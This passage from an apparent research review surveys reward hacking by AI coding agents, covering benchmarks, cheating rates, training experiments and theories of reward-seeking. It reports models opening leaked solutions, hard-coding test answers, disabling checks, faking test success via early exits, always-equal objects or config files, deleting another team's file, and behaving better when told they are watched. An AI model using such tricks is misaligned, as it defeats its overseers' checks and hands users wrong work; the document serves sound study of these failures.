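Much of this is better described as faulty programming than as "reward hacking". One agent did cheat, by writing a 2,900-line supposed compiler that looked up the test answers in a table. But many of the programs had parts that didn't share information properly, as a rushed human programmer's might. So the smaller gap in stronger models is better evidence that they write better programs than that they are less willing to cheat.

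The distinction matters less for training, because both kinds of program earn a false reward. A stronger model should earn fewer false rewards on tasks of the same size, but companies also give stronger models bigger tasks, where the worst gaps are wider. Giving the agents more steps to refine their programs didn't reliably help either. The typical gap never disappeared, and the worst gaps often grew.

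### Shortcuts left in plain sight

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured hacking without judging the agents' code. It used 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of practical command-line tasks, and left each task's solution and tests in a folder the agent could open. Software recorded every access to those files, and an agent that opened them counted as hacking. Other shortcuts went unrecorded, so the hacking rates are lower limits.

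The researchers ran five models with increasingly specific warnings. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai.

| Model | No warning | Vague warning | Warning of a leak | "Do not open solutions or tests" | "Do not read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
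| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

(The column headings paraphrase the warnings.)

The first column probably overstates dishonesty. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 used the reference solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. This wasn't deceptive, though copying is a poor way to earn a reward because the model learns little from it.

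Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the most realistic condition, because a developer can ask a model not to cheat but can't list loopholes that nobody has found yet. The warning roughly halved the hacking rate for four of the models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked more often. In one run, its reasoning addressed whether using the solution file was a hack and classified this as legitimate problem-solving.

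The study has only one model from each company, so it can't show how hacking changes with capability. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models, all except Gemini, on ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. The four cheated on 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks and at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on Roth and colleagues' own tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench, so a ranking on one benchmark may not hold on another.

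The range of 78% to 100% is higher than the 76% GPT-5 reached on the one-off SWE-bench tasks in 2025. But a comparison across two studies can't establish a rise, because the instructions can affect the rate so much. Changing them moved GPT-5 from 92% to 1% on the contest version.

### Harder tasks draw more attempts

Roth and colleagues grouped their tasks by how long the models took to solve them properly, and found that agents hacked more on the harder ones. In half of the runs that included a hack, the first one came in the first quarter of the run, so agents often hacked before they had tried very hard to solve the task.

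Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found a similar relation to difficulty where there was no shortcut to find. In the November 2026 study, nine models each tried 20 tasks three times. The tasks came from three large open-source projects: Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed the projects' later history, blocked internet access and let the models read files but not change them. Gui then counted attempts to obtain the answer by searching the project's history for the real fix, looking for deleted versions of it, or searching the rest of the computer. Because failed attempts also count, skill matters less here than in ImpossibleBench.

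Eight of the models came from Chinese companies, and nearly all of them made such attempts, usually after an honest effort had stalled. The two tasks that drew no such attempts look easy. One was to correct a badly formed email address in a copyright notice, and the other was to add a standard label for an image format. Gui measures difficulty by how much a model's reward varied between attempts at the same task. This measure is imperfect because a task that a model always fails has no variation either, but the examples fit the claim.

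Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui included as a baseline, made only one recorded attempt. It came on a task about a faulty build, where engineers would ordinarily search the system for installed packages. Gui infers that the other models learned the habit in training environments that leaked their answers. This is plausible, but the study examined only finished models, not their training.

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that cheating can greatly inflate a strong model's measured ability on long tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports an estimate of about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and roughly ten times that when it counted cheating as success. The model probably cheated mostly on the longest tasks, because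 extra passes on short ones would hardly have changed the estimate.

If cheating concentrates on tasks that a model can't solve, a falling cheating rate on a fixed benchmark is a poor guide to the rate in training. Suppose a model cheats successfully on one in ten of the tasks it can't solve honestly. On a benchmark where it solves 90% of the tasks, cheating makes up 1% of attempts and about 1% of passes. On new training tasks where it solves only 20%, cheating makes up 8% of attempts and 29% of passes. Companies that add harder tasks as their models improve, as Cursor does, keep moving training towards the second case.

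### The newest models

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table combines figures from the tracker and from Faisal's article.

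| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The margins of error are wide enough that the order of the leading models is uncertain. The range for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the leading models and the bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

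These rates cover much more than exploiting weak tests. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. A low score suggests that a model tends to respect the intent of a task, which should also make it less likely to exploit tests, but the score doesn't measure test exploitation directly.

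Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute are less encouraging, with no sign of steady improvement across three earlier OpenAI models. In the institute's cybersecurity tasks, a model has to find a hidden piece of text by a permitted route. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Differences of that size could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview had rates of 9.1% and 7.8%.

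A single model's results show how much the rate depends on the test. Claude Opus 5 appears in four of these comparisons.

| Test | What counts | Rate for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench, run by Roth and colleagues | Passing tests that contradict the task | 78% to 100% |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, no warning | Opening the solution or the tests | 30.7% |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, vague warning | The same | 17.4% |
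| Gray Swan's tracker | Cheating of any kind in agent tasks | 14.1% |
| EvilGenie, run by Roth and colleagues | Bypassing the problem or tampering with tests | At most 2% |

(The figures for ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie are the range and the maximum for the four models that Roth and colleagues ran.)

The rate also depends on what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested six leading models as agents that could see their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to see. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. A single percentage therefore can't describe how much a model exploits tests.

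### Whether models behave well because they recognize a test

Low rates on Gray Swan's tracker might mean that the newest models are better at recognizing evaluations and behave well only when they recognize one. A tentative experiment in November 2026 gives this some support. Claude Fable 5.2 exploited the tests 34% of the time under ordinary conditions and 7% of the time when the experimenters told it that they were measuring behavior. It also still exploited a flawed task from a real benchmark. A model that guesses it is being measured, without being told, might also exploit tests less often.

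But the drop also has a more innocent explanation. Evidence that a model's behavior is being measured is also evidence that how it passes the tests matters, which the task alone may not make clear. Roth and colleagues' warnings had a similar effect without mentioning measurement. The rate for Claude Opus 5 fell from 30.7% to 2.3% when the prompt mentioned a possible leak and asked the model not to exploit it. We would expect the Fable result if the model was hiding its cheating, but also if the task hadn't made clear which shortcuts counted as cheating.

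The second kind of confusion seems common. When UK AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time and often said the rules allowed them. If a model sees nothing wrong with a shortcut, being watched gives it no reason to avoid it.

Recognizing a test can even encourage a model to cheat. In one of Gui's runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that its task looked like a benchmark. It reasoned that benchmark builders sometimes leave the real fix in the project's history, so it searched there. When it found nothing, it wrote its own plan.

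Concealment is a smaller problem for false rewards in training than for safety testing. Training tasks also look like tests, so a model that behaves well whenever it suspects an evaluation might earn few false rewards in training, even if it cheated its users. The opposite case, which is worse for training, is a model that has learned to treat graded coding tasks as puzzles with a hidden answer. It would exploit those tasks but could still behave well in a safety evaluation that looks different.

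Some exploitation may also escape measurement because it has become more elaborate. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by a research institute that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, cites several sources that report more complex exploits with more steps. Zhong and colleagues had AI monitors read transcripts of known cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. A study that relies on an AI judge could therefore record a decline in cheating when a stronger model has only become harder to catch. Planting shortcuts for models to exploit avoids this problem, but it measures only the use of those shortcuts.

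### Capability, company, date and training

The trends described so far come from comparing models that differ in many ways. A newer model is usually more capable, but it has also had different training data and more training against cheating, often in response to its predecessor's cheating. Gray Swan's results show how hard it is to separate the effects of these differences.

The company that made a model seems to matter a great deal, since OpenAI and Anthropic produced all seven models with the lowest rates. But the rate also varies widely within a company. Google's Gemini 4 models range from 8.0% to 19.5%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash is at 62.8%. Flash is Google's name for its faster and cheaper models, so this difference could come from capability, date or training.

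Anthropic's models allow two slightly cleaner comparisons. The rate fell from 14.1% in Opus 5 to 4.1% in its successor, Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 is from the same generation as Opus 5.5 and has the same rate, although it is more capable. Together, these comparisons suggest that a change in training may have mattered more than capability, but the margins of error leave room for other explanations.

Newer models don't always cheat less, despite the decline at Anthropic. On ten of Gui's tasks, Kimi K2.7 made attempts only on the faulty build, where searching the system was reasonable. The newer Kimi K3 made attempts on three further tasks. Gui does not rank the models, and three runs per task are too few for a firm comparison.

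The Qwen Team's own experiment is still the strongest evidence that training can outweigh capability. Training with a monitor almost eliminated flagged passes. Because both versions of the model started with the same ability, the experiment comes closer to holding capability fixed than any of the comparisons between finished models.

The low rates of the newest models are therefore weak evidence against the Qwen Team's conclusion that developers must keep rebuilding their checks. If greater capability alone made models exploit tests more, we would expect the newest models to be the worst, and they are not. But if OpenAI and Anthropic achieved their low rates by finding exploits and training against them, they did the kind of work the Qwen Team called for, and their success doesn't show that a fixed test suite would have been enough.

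## Whether more reinforcement learning makes models exploit tests more

Following one model through training avoids the differences between companies that complicate comparisons of finished models. In most such studies, models exploited tests more as reinforcement learning went on. But the researchers usually left an easily exploited gap in the tests on purpose, and some also gave the model information about how to exploit it. The main exception, a study of OpenAI's o3, used checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a real training run, but it measured something broader than test exploitation.

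### A puzzle with editable tests

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the model must combine some numbers arithmetically, using each once, to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 7 make 24 as 7 × 3 + 5 − 2. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank space for the answer, and another with the test. An honest model fills in the blank, but the model can edit both files, so it can also change the target to a number it can reach or make the test accept any answer.

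The reward depends on whether the test file reports success. The researchers separately check whether the answer solves the original puzzle, but they never use that result in training. They count an attempt as reward hacking if it earns the reward without solving the puzzle, so they can measure the exact rate of reward hacking at every stage. The model cheats by tampering rather than by special-casing.

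Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models on this reward with GRPO. Only two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, although they could have edited the test at any time.

### How a few bad examples seed the habit

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues did this with solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping the 15,599 that passed the test file. Without being told to, o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer, and its cheating solutions passed the filter too. These cheating solutions made up about 1.2% of the final set, or fewer than 200 examples.

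After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but reinforcement learning quickly made cheating common. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not started cheating without the examples, reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training and more than 96% in the final evaluation. Their true success rates suffered, and some models stopped producing correct solutions they had found earlier.

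A likely reason is that training can only reinforce behavior the model sometimes produces. If a model cheats once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight rollouts contains a cheat. If it cheats in 1.2% of attempts, about one group in eleven does.

The researchers also removed the cheating examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the rest and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than in any other version of the experiment. The amount of reinforcement learning and the gap in the reward were the same in both cases, so neither was enough to make this model cheat.

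The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always disabled the check in the test file, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat on its own, changed the target instead.

Susceptibility did not consistently increase with model size. After the same fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B cheated less than 20% of the time, far less than the larger Qwen models, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all. One of the two models that cheated without any examples had only 3 billion parameters. Some small models also cheated far more when bad examples made up more of the fine-tuning data. The table shows the rates they reached with sets of 2,000 examples.

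| Model | 5% of examples cheat | 10% or 20% cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 80% | About 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | 45% to 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | 45% to 52% |

At 5%, these sets contained only 100 cheating examples, fewer than the original set. The share of cheating examples therefore seems to matter more than their number, although the smaller sets also gave the models less practice at solving the puzzle honestly. The experiment provides little evidence about whether size makes a model more likely to exploit tests, because the models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and there were so many exceptions.

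### From tampering to special-casing

Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. An AI monitor looked for programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned a constant chosen to pass them, so this part of the study does measure special-casing. Each rate is the share of flagged programs among those that passed the visible tests.

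The share of Qwen3-8B's passing programs that used special-casing rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning on the puzzle. The model had already seen the bad examples when the rate was 3%, so the increase came from reinforcement learning. Over both stages, the rate rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B.

These models had earned reward on the puzzle mainly by tampering with a test file, yet on HumanEval they wrote answers into the program. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit a reward rather than just one trick. Training on the puzzle may also have made the models worse at ordinary programming, in which case special-cased programs would make up more of their passes even if the models wrote no more of them. That alone would raise the rate from 3% to 17% only if legitimate passes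 fell from 97 to about 15 for every 3 special-cased ones, so it probably explains only some of the change.

A penalty for tampering reduced both kinds of cheating. When a cheating attempt earned less than an honest one, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating on the puzzle fell below 20%. The largest penalty tested lowered its special-casing rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Even a reward of 0.75 for cheating, instead of 1, worked fairly well on the puzzle. This makes sense under GRPO. In a group with seven cheating rollouts and one honest solution, the honest solution gets an advantage of +2.65 and each cheating rollout gets −0.38. But if one rollout cheats and the other seven fail, the cheating rollout gets +2.65, however small its reward. A mild penalty therefore does little on problems that the model can't solve.

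### A leaky evaluator and a strict one

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani et al., 2026) mainly studies how cheating spreads between AI agents. To produce agents that cheat, the researchers first trained four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for 500 GRPO steps each on 1,461 hard contest problems.

The reward came from a "leaky" evaluator, which ran a standard Python testing tool on files supplied by the model. This left three known ways to interfere:

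- The program can end the test run early with the code that signals success.
- It can return an object that Python treats as equal to anything, so every comparison succeeds.
- It can add a configuration file that makes the tool report failed tests as passed.

A "strict" evaluator blocks all three tricks. It calls the program directly in an isolated process and compares its output as text. Hu and colleagues used it only to check the results. They counted a program as a hack if it contained one of the tricks, passed the leaky evaluator and failed the strict one.

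In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the tricks, and the leaky pass rate rose in all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Instructions that prohibited the tricks delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. In another version, the instructions never mentioned cheating, but the models had earlier been trained on synthetic documents about how the testing environment works. All four still learned to cheat, although Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did so later and less often.

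The strict evaluator runs the same test inputs as the leaky one, so a program that contains the expected answers passes both. Hu and colleagues' count of hacks therefore leaves out this kind of special-casing, which they found accounted for most of the Qwen models' strict passes. Anyone who used the strict pass rate to measure ability would mistake special-casing for real progress.

The problems were so hard for these models that they could rarely earn the reward honestly. Knowing the tricks probably mattered too. Agents passed almost no cheating on to other agents if they had only the reinforcement learning or had only read the documents. This evidence is indirect because it measures what other agents copied, but it fits the finding in *Countdown-Code* that reinforcement learning amplifies cheating that something else has made available.

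### Training that rewards breaking a rule

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether teaching a model that cheating is wrong would keep it from later learning to cheat. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and wrote a short constitution with five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They trained the model on documents about the rules and on answers that followed them, then used reinforcement learning in which an AI judge rewarded obedience to the constitution. Finally, they trained it on coding tasks that rewarded cheating.

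Training on these coding tasks raised the cheating rate of the model without character training from 3% to 38% on the contest half of ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task. The models with character training also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution alongside the coding tasks did not reduce the cheating. ImpossibleBench counts any pass as cheating, so these rates combine special-casing with other ways of defeating the tests.

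The character training still helped on some tasks. Khursheed and colleagues also used short writing tasks with an obvious scoring flaw, such as a thank-you note graded by counting phrases like "grateful". After all the training, the models with the constitution still exploited these tasks less than the original model did. The rule seems to have still had some effect on tasks unlike those where the models had been rewarded for breaking it.

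The constitution may never have had much effect on software tasks. Before any training on exploitable tasks, the models with the constitution cheated about as often as the original model on the SWE-bench half of ImpossibleBench, so the experiment is a weaker test of whether good values survive reinforcement learning than it first appears. After that training, AI monitors caught a smaller share of these models' cheating than of the original model's, so teaching a rule and then rewarding violations could make the violations harder to find.

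### Siding with the grader

A model that has learned to special-case tests may have acquired a habit that earned rewards without knowing that a grader exists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies a different property, reward-seeking, which is the extent to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

Reward-seeking is hard to observe when the grader rewards what the user wants, because a reward-seeking model and an honest one then do the same thing. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research (an AI safety organization) and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of it on different sets of invented documents, such as articles and textbooks. One set implied that the grader prefers one thing and users or developers another, and the other set reversed the preferences. The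 more the copies' behavior differs in the direction of what each was taught the grader prefers, the more reward-seeking the model is. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might recognize the test and choose the answer it thinks the testers want.

They applied this method to checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training. Most of the coding evaluations concerned harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the effect changed comparatively little or not at all. This comparison makes it unlikely that later checkpoints were simply more influenced by any document they read.

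In a more serious case, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

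Without any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as in the first column, as we would expect if it already assumed the grader cared only about finished tasks. It kept its promise nearly every time when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so more training had not simply made it less honest.

None of these results measures whether o3 wrote more wrong programs that passed weak tests. A program can use the quotation marks that the grader rewards and still be correct. Reward-seeking could make a model write better code if it believed the tests were thorough. With weak tests, though, reward-seeking would be more adaptable than special-casing, because the model could look for a new gap whenever developers closed an old one.

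Højmark and colleagues found that a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests was much more reward-seeking than the original. Changing this version's belief about the grader shifted its behavior by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

The rise during ordinary training may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to OLMo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find a rise. This doesn't refute the original finding, because the study was a project for a training course and OLMo 3 probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3. But the evidence for a rise still comes from a single training run at one company.

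### Why varied training might favor general strategies

Two recent pieces of theory help explain how training could make a model more reward-seeking when nobody rewards that trait directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such traits follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In a simple form, the equation is:

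change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait earn more reward on average than outputs without it. Suppose that 20% of rollouts begin with a search for the tests, and that 60% of those rollouts pass, compared with 50% of the others. If each round of training made outputs more common in proportion to their rewards, one round would raise the share that search from 20% to 23%. On harder tasks, where the pass rates are 15% and 5%, the same ten-point difference would raise it to 43%. The share would rise even if searching were only correlated with passing and did not cause it. Real training does not follow this simple rule exactly, but Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched the changes in models trained with GRPO.

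*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a run has 10,000 training updates, split evenly among the kinds of task. With 10 kinds, each gets 1,000 updates, which is plenty to reinforce a trick that works only there. With 1,000 kinds, each gets 10, and the same trick may never take hold. A strategy that works on every kind of task can gain from all 10,000 updates in both cases. Similarly, an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, finds that with enough variety, reward-seeking can dominate by the end even if it is very rare at the start. The variety needed grows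 as a power of how rare it is.

Solving tasks properly is also a strategy that works across environments, so variety alone doesn't favor reward-seeking over honest work. If every test suite were perfect, both would earn the same reward. Weak tests favor reward-seeking because it also earns reward for wrong programs. If the prediction is right, adding many new tasks with the usual weak tests would protect against tricks that work on only one suite but encourage a general search for gaps in tests. The o3 results are compatible with this, but they follow one run over time and do not compare more varied training with less varied.

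### How close these runs are to ordinary training

Most of the training experiments made cheating easier than it normally is. In *Countdown-Code*, the model could edit its own test, and in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, it could supply files that changed how the testing tool worked. In the standard recipe for repository tasks, the final tests run after the model finishes, so developers can block such tampering by restoring the test files and isolating the program. These measures don't stop a wrong patch from passing when the tests fail to catch the error.

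The models were also small. Except in the study by Højmark and colleagues, none had more than 20 billion parameters. This could bias the results either way, because a more capable model needs to cheat less but is better at it. Some of the models learned how to cheat from instructions, documents or examples. Khalifa and colleagues' cheating examples are the most realistic of these aids, because a strong model produced them without being asked to cheat and they passed a filter that developers commonly use.

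In Zhang's runs with ordinary weak tests, by contrast, false rewards did not become more common. This is probably because each gap in the tests affected only one task, while disabling the check in a test file or ending a test run early works on every task.

Large companies' training probably lies between these cases. Repository tasks have many project-specific test gaps, but they can also share weaknesses, such as access to the original fix. The Qwen Team's run without a monitor, which rewarded looking up existing fixes, shows that a general shortcut can account for a large share of passes in realistic training. Wrong patches can also pass because of gaps in a single project's tests, but nobody has yet published a comparable record of how their share changes over a long run.
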